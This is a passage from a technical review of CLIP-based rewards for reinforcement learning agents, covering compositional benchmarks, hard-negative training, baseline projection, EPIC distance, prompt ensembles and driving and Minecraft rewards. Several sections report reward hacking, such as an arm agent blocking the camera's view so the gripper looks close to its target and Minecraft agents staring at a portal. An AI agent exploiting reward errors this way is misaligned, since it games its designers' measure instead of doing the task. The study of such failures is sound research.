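| "blue grass" (false) | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| "chestnut grass" (true) | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |

CLIP wrongly prefers "blue grass" to "brown grass". Hard-negative training corrects that pair, so an ordinary caption test would record an improvement, but it also moves the hard positive, the synonym "chestnut grass", from first place to last. All three scores fall by more than a third. Averaged over all the synonym cases, scores also fall and the hard positive also drops to last. DAC-LLM gives the original caption 0.160, the false one 0.134 and the hard positive 0.131, compared with 0.234, 0.226 and 0.229 for CLIP.

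Kamath and colleagues attribute this to training data in which every small change to a caption makes it false, so the model can lower the loss by detecting changes, whatever they mean. Adding hard positives removes that option. They had Llama 2 reword COCO captions with synonyms or a new word order, and trained on 591,753 sets of an original, a false and a reworded caption. As the table shows, this lowers the usual accuracy on synonyms by 5 points and raises the strict accuracy by 2. On reorderings, the strict accuracy hardly changes.

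Hard positives improve performance on synonyms only for attributes, where strict accuracy rises from 60.8% to 67.7%. For relations, it falls slightly, from 52.6% to 51.9%. This might be because Llama 2 seldom reworded the relations, but the results were much the same when Kamath and colleagues generated extra examples with reworded relations. Learning to ignore one kind of change also doesn't teach the model to ignore others. A model trained only on reorderings got 51.6% on synonyms, compared with 58.0% for a model trained on both reorderings and synonyms. Hard negatives are still necessary, because without them the model learns that small changes never matter.

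Peleg and colleagues confirm the problem with DAC-LLM on SugarCrepe++, whose extra true captions came from a different source. When a word is replaced, DAC-LLM scores 89.4% on SugarCrepe and CLIP scores 80.0%. On SugarCrepe++, where the second true caption must also score higher than the false one, DAC-LLM falls to 53.7% and CLIP to 69.5%. While building CLIC, they found that training on joined images with one hard negative improved scores on SugarCrepe but not on SugarCrepe++. Scores on SugarCrepe++ improved when they added several true captions per image and the loss term that pulls two reordered captions together.

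### What the repair costs elsewhere

The loss of performance on ordinary tasks varies too much between methods to be an unavoidable result of training with hard negatives. Peleg and colleagues compared classification on ImageNet with retrieval on COCO, where a query counts as correct if a right answer is among the first five results. TripletCLIP, in this table, also trains on images generated from the false captions.

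| Model | Fine-tuning images | ImageNet | Finding the caption | Finding the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | – | 63.3 | 74.1 | 54.6 |
| NegCLIP | COCO | 60.9 | 83.6 | 72.2 |
| DAC-LLM | CC3M | 51.1 | 63.3 | 58.1 |
| TripletCLIP | CC3M, CC12M | 54.8 | 72.3 | 56.8 |
| CLIC | COCO | 62.7 | 82.9 | 68.2 |
| CLIC | CC12M | 62.2 | 76.9 | 60.8 |

The models fine-tuned on COCO have an advantage in the retrieval columns. CLIC's version trained on CC12M, a set of web images, lacks that advantage and still improves retrieval in both directions, though it loses one point on ImageNet.

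Much of the loss in ImageNet accuracy may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from hard negatives. When Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO without hard negatives, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 53.2%. It fell to 50.4% with hard negatives, and to 49.9% with hard positives as well. Fine-tuning alone therefore caused about three quarters of the drop, and adding hard positives recovered none of it.

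DeGLA uses a self-distillation term to preserve CLIP's classification ability. In tests by Hu and colleagues, adding false captions alone lowered CLIP's average classification accuracy from 61.0% to 55.4%. The terms that separate true from false captions raised it to 56.9%, and self-distillation to 58.7%. Giving self-distillation more weight preserved more of this ability but lowered the compositional scores. Structure-CLIP, which builds its false captions from a graph of the objects and their relations, has no such term, and its accuracy fell to 43.8%.

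### A reward that depends on the wording

None of these studies trained an agent, so the consequences for rewards are an inference. Suppose the goal is brown grass and the reward comes from the hard-negative model above. The same photograph scores 0.152 for "brown grass" and 0.134 for "chestnut grass", depending on which the designer writes. If scores above 0.14 count as success, the agent succeeds only with the first wording. Subtracting the score for "blue grass" doesn't help, because the result is +0.009 with the first wording and −0.009 with the second.

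How much this matters depends on how the agent uses the score. If a new wording lowers every image's score by the same amount, the ranking of states stays the same, and so does the best policy in episodes of fixed length. The harm comes when the wording changes the scores of some images more than others. Hard-positive tests compare captions for one image, so they can't measure how often that happens.

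"A red cube on a blue cube" and "a blue cube under a red cube" describe the same stack, but NegCLIP's accuracy rose by 34 points for "on" and fell by 21 for "under". A reward designer has no obvious way to know which sentence will make a better reward without testing both on labelled images.

### Ranking images for a fixed caption

An even larger gap in the evidence is that most of these benchmarks don't test what a reward does, which is compare different images against the same caption. Of the 17 that Udandarao and colleagues surveyed, ten only vary the caption for a fixed image. SVO-Probes and COLA vary the image for a fixed caption, and Winoground, ColorSwap, COCO-Counterfactuals, EqBen-Video and CounterCurate test both directions.

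*BiVLC* adds a larger test of both. Miranda and colleagues generated four pictures for each false caption in SugarCrepe. Annotators chose the best one and threw out cases where no picture fitted or where the picture also matched the original caption. This removed 61% and left 2,933 items with two images and two captions each. Scoring follows Winoground, so guessing gives 25% in each direction. People scored 90% when choosing captions and 93% when choosing images, while CLIP scored 76% and 52%.

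The results for swaps are much lower. *BiVLC* introduced the TROHN models in this table. TROHN-Text was trained on 3.7 million captions, mostly false ones written by a language model. TROHN-Img was trained on about 300,000 sets that also include an image generated from the false caption.

| Model | SugarCrepe, all types | Swaps: choosing the caption | Swaps: choosing the image |
|---|---|---|---|
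| Guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| CLIP | 76.6 | 46.5 | 16.2 |
| Plain fine-tuning on COCO | 84.7 | 51.5 | 25.1 |
| NegCLIP | 85.6 | 47.1 | 24.2 |
| TROHN-Text | 93.4 | 54.3 | 25.4 |
| GNM | 81.8 | 50.7 | 17.8 |
| TROHN-Img | 89.4 | 62.4 | 32.0 |

The last column, which tests choosing the image, is the most relevant to rewards. TROHN-Text leads on SugarCrepe by a wide margin, but even with millions of false captions it only matches plain fine-tuning at choosing the image. NegCLIP does slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. Only training on false images helps, and apparently only if they show the right kind of error. GNM also trains on false images, but it makes them by replacing things in a picture, never by swapping them, and it barely improves on CLIP at choosing the image.

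The reason is that training with false captions pushes them away from the true image but doesn't push false images away from the true caption, and a reward needs that second distance to be large. TROHN-Img also pushes false images away from the true caption. It might do better with cleaner data, since the share of cases that annotators removed from *BiVLC* suggests that well over half of TROHN-Img's training sets may be faulty.

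One should not take the 16% literally, however, because generated pictures tend to get higher scores than photographs. Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2025), in *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality*, attribute this to how clearly generated pictures show the objects in the caption. If the generated picture wins under both captions, the model fails the item. To exclude this effect, they rendered both images of each pair with the same CLEVR software and swapped colours, sizes, materials or quantities. CLIP chose the right images in 6.4% of these pairs, and the largest version of SigLIP 2, a newer contrastive model, did so in 13.9%. Picture style therefore can't be the whole cause of the failures.

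The training-free method described earlier, which compares crops with phrases, raised these scores to 33.2% for CLIP and 62.5% for the large SigLIP 2. SigLIP 2 scored over 90% on colours and materials but only about 30% on sizes and quantities. None of the four swaps changes which object is on top.

Winoground also avoids the problem of generated images by using photographs, and fine-tuned models do no better there. DAC-LLM chooses the correct image 10.5% of the time and TripletCLIP 11.2%, compared with 11.0% for CLIP. The best contrastive result that Peleg and colleagues report is 17.5%, for CLIC applied to CLIPS, a larger model that scored 16.0% without it.

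Baseline projection with the swapped caption could avoid some of this, because a model that picks the right caption for each image will also rank the pair correctly under projection, barring overshoot. This guarantee holds for 46.5% of *BiVLC* swaps with CLIP, 47.1% with NegCLIP and 62.4% with TROHN-Img (middle column of the table). Projection may also rank some of the other pairs correctly, but NegCLIP's false captions raise the guaranteed share by less than one point, while plain fine-tuning raises it by five.

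## Baseline projection in policy training: the humanoid experiments

Caption benchmarks involve no agents, so they give only indirect evidence of what an agent would learn from a repaired reward. Rocamonde and colleagues, who introduced baseline projection, trained agents, but their main results with a simulated humanoid use α = 0, the plain cosine reward. The evidence on projection itself is much weaker and comes from smaller experiments in the same paper and a few later studies.

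### Eight poses from one sentence each

The humanoid is a jointed figure in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Its standard task is to stand up, for which the simulator supplies a reward based on the height of the body's centre of mass. The other seven poses had no hand-written reward. For each pose, the experiment went as follows:

1. The agent acts in episodes of 100 steps. CLIP scores the rendered images against the goal caption, in batches of 3,200.
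2. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm that reuses stored experience, updates the policy 100 times for every 100 steps.
3. Training lasts 10 million steps, or 100,000 episodes. The researchers do this with four random seeds and keep the saved policy that earned the highest CLIP reward.
4. A rater watches 100 episodes of that policy and records how long the humanoid held the pose, in quarters of an episode. An episode is a success if the humanoid held it for at least half the steps.

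The CLIP model was ViT-bigG-14, the largest one publicly available at the time. All the goal captions begin with "a humanoid robot".

| Pose | Rest of the goal caption | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | "kneeling" | 100% |
| Lotus position | "seated down, meditating in the lotus position" | 100% |
| Standing up | "standing up" | 100% |
| Arms raised | "standing up, with both arms raised" | 100% |
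| Splits | "practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" | 100% |
| Hands on hips | "standing up with hands on hips" | 64% |
| Arms crossed | "standing up, with its arms crossed" | 0% |
| One leg | "standing up on one leg" | 0% |

These were the first captions that Rocamonde and colleagues tried. For the three poses below 100%, they also tried other wordings and training settings, without much improvement.

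The only rater was one of the authors. Rocamonde and colleagues warn that the labels might be misleading, and they published videos so that others can judge. Bias seems unlikely to have turned a failure at kneeling into a 100% success rate, since the written criteria require both knees on the floor and no loss of balance. The 64% is less certain because the paper's main text counts an episode at exactly half as a success, while a note in the appendix counts only episodes above half.

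The percentages also describe only one policy per pose, the best of four training runs by CLIP reward, so they don't measure how often a single run would succeed. The selection uses only the CLIP reward, though, so a designer without labels could do the same.

Each of the eight captions describes one figure in one pose, and no two use the same words in a different arrangement, so none of the poses is a swap test. An encoder that only counts words can tell "kneeling" from "standing up". A swap test would reward the policy for matching "a humanoid robot with its left arm raised and its right arm lowered" and check which arm goes up. The five successes are good evidence that a cosine reward can teach a recognisable pose, but they don't address the problem of the two stacks.

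### Reward curves for a pole and a car

Rocamonde and colleagues first examined projection in two classic control tasks. In CartPole, a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. In MountainCar, a weak car rocks back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to reach a flag at the top of the hill. Each task has one variable that largely measures progress (the pole's angle in CartPole and the car's position in MountainCar), so the researchers could plot the CLIP reward against that variable at different values of α.

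For CartPole, the reward peaked when the pole was upright at every α, and projection made little difference. For MountainCar, the reward peaked in roughly the right place, but the curve was poorly shaped and would be hard to learn from. The standard rendering is very abstract, so the researchers added textures to the car and the mountain. With both textures and projection, the curve became smooth, and at larger α it resembled the slope of the hill.

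The car example shows most clearly how projection should work. As the car climbs, the image shifts from matching "a car in the mountain" towards matching "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag", and the reward rises.

The results from agents trained on these rewards are less informative. Before training, the researchers removed the rule that ends a CartPole episode when the pole falls. With that rule in place, any positive reward would teach the task, because keeping the pole up prolongs the episode and collects more reward. At most values of α, the agents succeeded 100% of the time on CartPole and on the textured MountainCar, so the success rates don't measure how much projection helped. There was room for improvement on the original MountainCar, but training failed there.

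### EPIC distance, and what it found for kneeling

Training an agent for every setting is expensive, and so is rating the result. For kneeling, Rocamonde and colleagues therefore also compared the rewards directly with human labels, using EPIC distance. The name stands for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, and the distance between two reward functions is

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

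Here ρ is the correlation between the two rewards over a chosen set of transitions, after a standardising step. That step removes bonus terms that can't change which policy is best. If a reward depends only on the state the agent reaches, the step only subtracts a constant, which doesn't change the correlation. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change it either.

For a goal-based task, the true reward is 1 in goal states and 0 everywhere else. If a share p of the images show the goal, the correlation becomes

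$$\rho = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\frac{\bar R_{\text{goal}}-\bar R_{\text{other}}}{\sigma_R}$$

The numerator is the average CLIP reward of goal images minus that of all other images, and σ_R is the standard deviation of the CLIP reward over the whole set. The distance is therefore small when goal images score well above the rest, relative to how much scores vary. It is 0 for a perfect reward, 0.71 for an uncorrelated one, and 1 for a perfectly anticorrelated one. A distance of 0.6 corresponds to a correlation of 0.28, and 0.4 to 0.68.

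The images came from policies saved during the best training run with the largest CLIP model. An author labelled each image as kneeling or not. Projection lowered the EPIC distance for all four CLIP models tested, and lowered it most for the smaller ones. Since the distance ignores scale, projection must have improved how well the reward separates kneeling from other states, rather than just rescaling it.

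It is unknown whether this helps an agent. Agents trained with the largest model already learned to kneel perfectly without projection, so projection could not improve that result. Agents trained with the smaller models all failed to learn it, and Rocamonde and colleagues report no agent trained on a smaller model with projection. That is the obvious next experiment, because the EPIC results suggest projection could help most there.

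EPIC distance depends on which images are in the set, so it can also hide the error that matters for the cubes. For example, a reward that is 1 for any stack and 0 otherwise can't tell the right stack from the wrong one. The following figures come from applying the formula to this reward on two invented sets of images.

| Right stack | Wrong stack | No stack | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 49% | 0.10 |
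| 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.46 |

The reward looks excellent on the first set, although an agent trained with that reward could build the wrong stack every time. A designer who uses EPIC distance to choose α should therefore include plenty of wrong stacks in the labelled images. Images from an agent's own training may contain very few wrong stacks, particularly if the agent learned to build the right one.

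### The three poses that projection did not rescue

Rocamonde and colleagues report their most direct test of projection in the appendix. They trained new agents on the three poses that had gone badly, with α at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and rated them the same way. The agents did about as well at 0.2 as at 0, and worse at larger values.

The researchers suggest two possible reasons. Projection may be more useful for small CLIP models than for large ones, or it may improve the reward by too little to show up in the trained agent. Either would explain why nothing changed at 0.2, but not why performance fell at 0.4 and 0.6.

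The choice of baseline caption could be part of the problem. The change from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed" includes both standing up and crossing the arms, so an agent can move a long way in that direction just by standing. With "a humanoid robot standing up" as the baseline, the difference between the captions would have been mostly about the arms. Projection also brings any noise in the baseline caption's score into the reward. If the direction contains little about the arms, the noise comes with little benefit.

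Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that crossed arms and hands on hips failed because these poses look too much like ordinary standing for CLIP to distinguish them. The rating criteria give an idea of the near misses they had in mind. Hands that touch without crossing don't count as crossed arms, and hands on the chest don't count as hands on hips. If CLIP scores such poses as highly as the correct ones, the agent receives false-positive rewards.

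That explanation is plausible but incomplete, since the hands-on-hips pose succeeded in 64% of episodes and the crossed-arms pose in none. Perhaps hands on hips are easier to see because they leave a gap between arm and body, whereas crossed arms lie flat against the chest.

Lindner and colleagues attribute the failure to stand on one leg to the simulator, where the humanoid's round feet may make the pose very hard or even impossible to hold. They add that the robot can briefly perform the poses it failed to learn, including this one, but a success requires holding the pose for 50 steps out of 100.

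A better reward might fix the problem if CLIP can't recognise crossed arms, but no reward will fix it if the humanoid's feet are too round. A designer could tell which explanation applies by comparing CLIP's scores for labelled images of the pose with its scores for ordinary standing, and by training an agent on a hand-written reward that uses the true contact between foot and floor. The paper reports EPIC distances only for kneeling, so they don't show which explanation is right for any of the failed poses.

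### Textures, camera and model size

Changes unrelated to projection had far larger effects. For the kneeling task, Rocamonde and colleagues made the colours of the humanoid and its background more realistic, and replaced a camera that moves with the humanoid with a fixed one angled slightly downwards.

| Textures | Camera | Success at kneeling |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 36% |
| Realistic | Original | 91% |
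| Realistic | Fixed | 100% |

The textures added 55 percentage points and the camera another 9. The experiment didn't test the fixed camera with the original textures, so the camera might matter more when the picture is unrealistic. The textures probably helped because CLIP learned from internet images, few of which look like a bare simulator. A designer whose CLIP reward isn't working should probably change the rendering before trying different values of α.

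Realistic rendering helps CLIP recognise what is in the picture. It seems unlikely to help much with the two stacks, because CLIP also fails swap tests on ordinary photographs.

The size of the CLIP model mattered even more. Rocamonde and colleagues trained agents to kneel using four models, which were, from smallest to largest, RN50, ViT-L-14, ViT-H-14 and ViT-bigG-14. Agents trained with the first three had a success rate of 0%, while those trained with ViT-bigG-14 had a success rate of 100%. The reward improved more gradually, with its EPIC distance falling roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size.

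This makes any modest improvement in a reward hard to judge. A small fall in EPIC distance could matter a great deal if projection moves a model from just below the threshold to just above it, but it might equally well make no difference to any agent. The only way to find out is to train an agent on the projected reward.

One reason for the sudden jump may be that the labelled images came from an agent trained with the largest model. An agent trained with a smaller model will find different states, perhaps ones where its reward is badly wrong, and the EPIC distance doesn't cover those. In preliminary experiments with smaller CLIP models, Lindner and colleagues saw what looked like reward hacking, where the agent scores well by exploiting mistakes in the reward. This behaviour disappeared with larger models.

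For kneeling, a larger model was clearly a better repair than projection, though the evidence is limited to one pose and two random seeds per model. RN50 also differs from the other three models in architecture and training data, so size isn't the only difference. Lindner and colleagues expected other tasks to show the same pattern but didn't test this because human ratings are expensive.

Scale looks much less promising for arrangement. Larger models seem to get better at recognising a kneeling figure, but not much better at telling which cube is on top. The largest model in the humanoid experiments still failed completely at crossed arms, and later, stronger contrastive models, including the largest SigLIP 2, also do badly on swap tests.

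### What later experiments add

Several later papers compare their methods with the CLIP reward of Rocamonde and colleagues, but often without baseline projection. *RLZero* (2024) trained agents on 25 tasks with four simulated bodies, one of them a two-dimensional humanoid, using the SigLIP cosine between image and caption as the reward. Its own method generates a video of the requested behaviour, then finds a policy that imitates it. When GPT-4o was used to compare videos of the results, this method had a win rate of 83.2% against the cosine-trained agents. The cosine reward did poorly, but it was used without projection, so the result isn't evidence about projection.

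In *MVR*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added CLIP's image-text similarity to the ordinary task reward on HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid. They used ViT-H-14, the 986-million-parameter model that had failed to teach kneeling. The next table gives average returns for some of the tasks, out of a maximum of 1,000.

| Task | Task reward only | With CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|
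| Stand | 577 | 729 |
| Balance (simple) | 257 | 654 |
| Sit (simple) | 822 | 294 |
| Run | 648 | 15 |
| Slide | 515 | 163 |

The CLIP score helped on three of the five static tasks and hurt on three of the four that involve motion. Luo and colleagues explain that an image score for "running" is highest in one pose, so the agent tries to stay in that pose instead of running. Projection has the same flaw because it also scores one image at a time. The results are noisy, with three seeds per task. To save time, Luo and colleagues trained a separate model to predict the CLIP scores instead of computing them at every step.

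Projection itself appears in fewer papers. One of the methods *DriveMind* compares is a version for driving, (s − b)·(g − b). It has no α and, unlike the original, keeps rising when the image passes the goal caption. Despite its similar name, the "baseline penalty" of Zhang and colleagues in *Reward-Zero* is a different method, which penalises similarity to the starting image.

Ateş, Kahraman and Topal (2026) come closest to a new test of α in *RMTL*. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a red cube, using the largest Perception Encoder model and the average score from six cameras. The baseline caption was "a robot gripper and a red cube on a table". They then computed the reward for the same recorded episodes with α from 0 to 1.

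Larger values of α stretched the reward over a wider range but hardly changed its shape, so the curves lay close together after rescaling. Projection can stretch the reward when the match with the baseline caption falls as the match with the goal caption rises. It doesn't always do so, and in the earlier worked example it shrank the gap between the two states.

Ateş and colleagues chose α = 0.9 because larger reward differences between steps give the learning algorithm a stronger signal. But enlarging these differences doesn't by itself change how the reward ranks states. Their training setup then rescales the rewards to between −1 and 0, which probably undoes much of the enlargement. Projection therefore seems to have contributed little on this task, unlike on kneeling and MountainCar. Its effect may depend on the model, since Rocamonde and colleagues also found smaller gains from projection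 with larger models.

All the agents were trained at α = 0.9, so their success rates can't show what projection added. Projection wasn't enough by itself, since the agent never succeeded with one caption for the whole task. With separate captions for approaching, gripping and lifting the cube, and a learned rule for switching between them, it succeeded about 98% of the time. Those agents also received a bonus for actual success, computed from the true positions, and practised from easier starting positions first. There was only one cube, so the task involved no choice between arrangements.

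In 2025, three students in a Stanford reinforcement learning course tested CLIP rewards with projection on other tasks. Their coursework deserves less weight than the published experiments. On CartPole, they found the best-shaped reward with α between 0.25 and 0.5, and the agent learned the task. On two small grid worlds, Minigrid and Taxi, agents trained with CLIP rewards had a success rate of 0%. Agents trained with scores from Gemma 3, a generative model that writes out a score for each image, reached 100% and 93% on the same tasks.

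The generative model, Gemma 3, also had trouble judging where objects were. In a task of reaching a target with a robot arm, agents rewarded by Gemma 3 learned to put the gripper on the camera's line of sight to the target, where it looked close whatever its real distance. They reached the target in 7% of episodes with one camera angle and 41% with two. A stronger model can't recover depth that a single picture doesn't show. An agent could exploit the same limitation in a stacking task by placing one cube behind another so that they appear stacked.

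The Minigrid experiment comes closest to testing projection on an arrangement of objects. The task is to move a red triangle to a green square. The goal caption is "grid with red triangle on top of green square", and the baseline is "grid with red triangle and green square". Both captions name the same objects, so the direction between their embeddings should represent little except the spatial relation.

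The reward was highest with the triangle on the square. Everywhere else it stayed between about 0.53 and 0.58, with no clear rise towards the goal, and the agent moved about at random. This weakness is expected when the baseline names the same objects as the goal, because it leaves little reward for getting closer. The correct peak also doesn't prove that CLIP detected which object was on top, because the picture changes visibly when the two shapes overlap. To test that, the students would have had to compare the reward with that for a picture of a green square on top of a red triangle.

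## Prompt ensembles, contrast prompts and starting-image penalties

Baseline projection adds one caption to the reward. A designer can also add other wordings of the goal, descriptions of outcomes to avoid, or the first image of the episode. None of these requires retraining CLIP, but they can only use differences already present in its scores.

### Averaging several wordings

The wording of a goal can greatly affect how well an agent trained on CLIP scores performs. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) trained agents to open apps on a simulated Android phone and tried four templates for the goal caption. Specific descriptions such as "Screenshot of Gmail on Android" worked better than commands such as "Open Gmail". They suspect the reason is CLIP's training data, whose captions usually describe what a picture shows.

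With a prompt ensemble, the designer doesn't have to pick one wording. If K wordings have embeddings g₁ to g_K, the ensemble and its reward are

$$\bar g = \frac{\sum_k g_k}{\lVert\sum_k g_k\rVert}, \qquad R(s) = s\cdot\bar g = \frac{\sum_k s\cdot g_k}{\lVert\sum_k g_k\rVert}$$

The denominator is the same for every image, so the ensemble ranks images by their average score over the wordings. The ensemble adds no computation during training, because the designer calculates the average embedding once.

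Radford and colleagues used this method in 2021 to improve CLIP's classification of photographs. On ImageNet, writing "a photo of a dog" instead of "dog" raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Averaging 80 templates, such as "a photo of a big dog" and "a photo of a small dog", added another 3.5 points.

Averaging reduces errors that differ between wordings. Suppose the correct stack of cubes leads the swapped one by 0.006, −0.002, 0.003 and 0.001 under four wordings. A designer using only the second wording would reward the wrong stack, but the average lead is 0.002, so the ensemble ranks the stacks correctly. If a shadow lowers the correct stack's score by 0.004 under every wording, the average lead falls to −0.002, and adding more wordings with the same error won't remove that error.

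Ignoring word order is an error that all the prompts in an ensemble can share. An encoder that only counts words gives "a red cube on a blue cube" and "a red cube on top of a blue cube" slightly different embeddings, but under either prompt it gives a red-on-blue stack and a blue-on-red stack the same score, so their average scores are also equal.

An ensemble can also remove an advantage that the correct image has only because of a caption's word order. NegCLIP's results on "on" and "under" suggested that it scores captions higher when they name the more prominent object first. If the upper cube looks more prominent, this bias favours the correct stack when the caption is "a red cube on a blue cube" and the swapped stack when it is "a blue cube under a red cube". Averaging the scores for the two captions cancels the bias, so any remaining lead has to come from the relation.

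None of this evidence comes from an ensemble used as a reward. Baumli and colleagues tried their templates one at a time, and ImageNet's labels name single objects. Neither experiment changed only the arrangement of the objects.

### Scoring the goal against other captions

Baumli and colleagues turned CLIP's scores into a multiple-choice question, with the goal caption g competing against contrast prompts, in their case captions for other tasks. The probability of the goal is

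$$p(s) = \frac{\exp(s\cdot g/\tau)}{\sum_{l}\exp(s\cdot l/\tau)}$$

where l runs over all the captions, including g, and τ is a temperature as in CLIP's training loss. The agent earns a reward of 1 if p(s) exceeds a threshold β, and 0 otherwise. Like full baseline projection, this ignores anything that raises all the scores equally.

With a single contrast prompt g′, the condition p(s) > β is equivalent to

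$$s\cdot g - s\cdot g' > \tau\,\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

This applies a cutoff to the same difference that full baseline projection uses to rank images. At a temperature of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.9, the goal caption has to score 0.022 higher than the contrast prompt. With several contrast prompts and a low temperature, the highest-scoring contrast prompt largely determines the result.

The reward therefore depends heavily on the choice of contrast prompts. In the earlier invented example, the correct stack has a cosine of 0.30 with the goal caption and 0.28 with the swapped one, and the swapped stack has 0.31 and 0.33. If the contrast prompts are "a green ball" and "an open drawer", each scoring 0.20, both stacks get a probability above 0.999 and earn the full reward. If the contrast prompt is the swapped caption, "a blue cube on a red cube", the correct stack gets a probability of 0.88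 and the swapped stack gets 0.12.

The designer can also add "two cubes side by side" as a third caption. If the swapped caption is the only contrast, two cubes on the table may match both captions equally, which gives a probability of 0.5. If the third caption scores 0.02 higher than the other two, that probability falls to 0.11.

With a threshold of 0.5 and the swapped caption as the only contrast, the reward rule is the same as the swap test, so the swapped stack earns the reward whenever CLIP fails the test on it. CLIP passed on 58% of Koishigarina and colleagues' CLEVR images. On those images, this rule would reward 42% of the swapped scenes and withhold the reward from 42% of the correct ones. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of false rewards, but also the number of correct ones.

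Baumli and colleagues drew their contrast prompts at random from the other tasks in the environment and kept them fixed throughout training. Besides the phone, they used Playhouse, a simulated home where agents had to find objects, lift them, or put one object near another. The agents learned only from the CLIP reward. The researchers recorded the true reward for evaluation, and it rose along with the CLIP reward, although a gap remained between the two. They saw no reward hacking within the training budget. The CLIP models ranged from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and the larger ones gave more accurate rewards and better agents.

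These results show that the full method can work, but Baumli and colleagues did not test it without the contrast prompts or compare different sets of them. They also did not test arrangement alone. "Near" is symmetric, so putting A near B gives the same result as putting B near A.

### MineCLIP and the value of subtracting chance

An earlier reward of this kind comes from *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a set of tasks and data for the game Minecraft. Its scoring model, MineCLIP, compares the last 16 frames with a caption. Fan and colleagues started from CLIP, added layers that combine the frames, and trained the model on 640,000 YouTube clips paired with what the players were saying. Unlike the other rewards in this section, this one changes the model as well as the formula.

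For the goal "shear a sheep", the contrast prompts include "milk a cow", "hunt a sheep" and "hunt a cow". With N captions in total and P as the probability of the goal, the reward is

$$r = \max\left(P - \frac{1}{N},\ 0\right)$$

Guessing would give the goal a probability of 1/N, so the agent gets no reward unless the model gives the goal a higher probability than that. Fan and colleagues compared this with using the raw probability P as the reward at every step. They also tested CLIP without the Minecraft training and a hand-written reward based on the true game state. The table shows success rates in per cent.

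| Task | Unadapted CLIP | MineCLIP, raw probability | MineCLIP, chance subtracted | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 0.0 | 8.6 | 64.5 | 62.8 |
| Hunt a cow | 0.0 | 0.0 | 83.5 | 48.3 |
| Shear a sheep | 0.0 | 0.8 | 12.1 | 52.3 |
| Hunt a sheep | 0.0 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 41.9 |

Subtracting a constant from the reward accounts for nearly all of the success on the cow tasks, probably because a successful hunt ends the episode. An agent rewarded on every frame loses further reward by finishing, so giving no reward for uninformative frames reduces its incentive to delay. The results vary a lot between the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 37 points for milking a cow.

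The raw probability also caused a problem when the target stood still, because agents looking for a portal learned to stare at it from a distance. For such tasks Fan and colleagues rewarded the change in probability since the previous step, so continuing to look at the same view added no reward. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023), a later Minecraft paper, instead subtracted a fixed number from the MineCLIP score and rewarded the agent only when the score reached a new high for the episode. Either method could stop an agent from collecting reward by staring at a half-built stack of cubes, but the swapped stack would still receive as much reward as the correct one if their scores were equal.

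The animal tasks come fairly close to testing composition. Cows, sheep and pigs are all present, and acting on the wrong animal counts as a failure, so recognising a sheep somewhere isn't enough. But the captions vary in their verbs and animals, and no two differ only in who does what to whom. The agents also received a bonus for true success, which could have taught them to choose the right animal even if MineCLIP couldn't distinguish the animals. Like the experiments by Baumli and colleagues, these don't include a version without contrast prompts.

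### Rewarding a car for avoiding a collision

Safe driving is harder to describe than a crash, so *LORD* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2024) uses no goal caption, only a caption of an unwanted outcome, "White car collides with a blue car." The reward is 1 minus the cosine similarity between that caption and the image.

They trained cars in a simple motorway simulator, after replacing its coloured rectangles with pictures of cars. They compared the unwanted caption with the wanted caption "White car drives safely," and tried a video model in place of CLIP. They also trained a car on a constant reward for each step it survived. They tested each policy on 17 drives in each of three traffic settings, and the table gives the number of drives without a collision.

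| Reward | Training traffic | Denser traffic | Densest traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 17 | 15 | 9 |
| Image, wanted caption | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Image, unwanted caption | 17 | 15 | 11 |
| Video, wanted caption | 17 | 13 | 10 |
| Video, unwanted caption | 17 | 15 | 14 |

The unwanted caption clearly works better than the wanted one, but its image version only matches the constant reward in the first two settings and gains just two drives in the third. CLIP's cosines are usually around 0.2 to 0.3, so 1 minus the cosine gives a reward of about 0.7 or 0.8 for almost any frame. This is close to a constant reward for staying on the road, and a car can maximise it by avoiding crashes even if CLIP hardly recognises a crash. The video version gives better evidence that the caption itself helps.

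*VLM-RL* (2024) uses a wanted caption, "the road is clear with no car accidents", and an unwanted one, "two cars have collided with each other on the road". The difference between their scores sets a target speed. The final reward depends on how close the car's speed is to that target, whether the car stays near the centre of its lane, and whether it steers steadily.

This paper includes the ablation that the earlier ones lack. Success here means reaching the destination on test routes with other cars.

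| Reward | Uses measurements from the car | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax with threshold | No | 0% |
| Baseline projection | No | 0% |
| Unwanted caption only (*LORD*) | No | 0% |
| *LORD* plus a reward for speed | Speed only | 67% |
| *VLM-RL*, wanted caption only | Yes | 75% |
| *VLM-RL*, unwanted caption only | Yes | 77% |
| *VLM-RL*, both captions | Yes | 93% |

The first three agents hardly moved, but their way of using captions may still be useful, because adding a speed reward took *LORD* from 0% to 67%. Most of the gap between the top and bottom of the table probably comes from the measurements. The last three rows isolate the effect of the captions better, and there the second caption adds 16 to 18 percentage points. Some of that gain could still come from scaling, because *VLM-RL* converts score differences between −0.03 and 0 into target speeds. The scores for a single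 caption would fall outside this range, so the single-caption versions need a different one.

The wanted caption is an odd choice because CLIP handles negation badly. If CLIP ignores the "no" in "no car accidents", it will match the caption to pictures of accidents. The unwanted caption may offset this, since a picture of a crash should match it even better.

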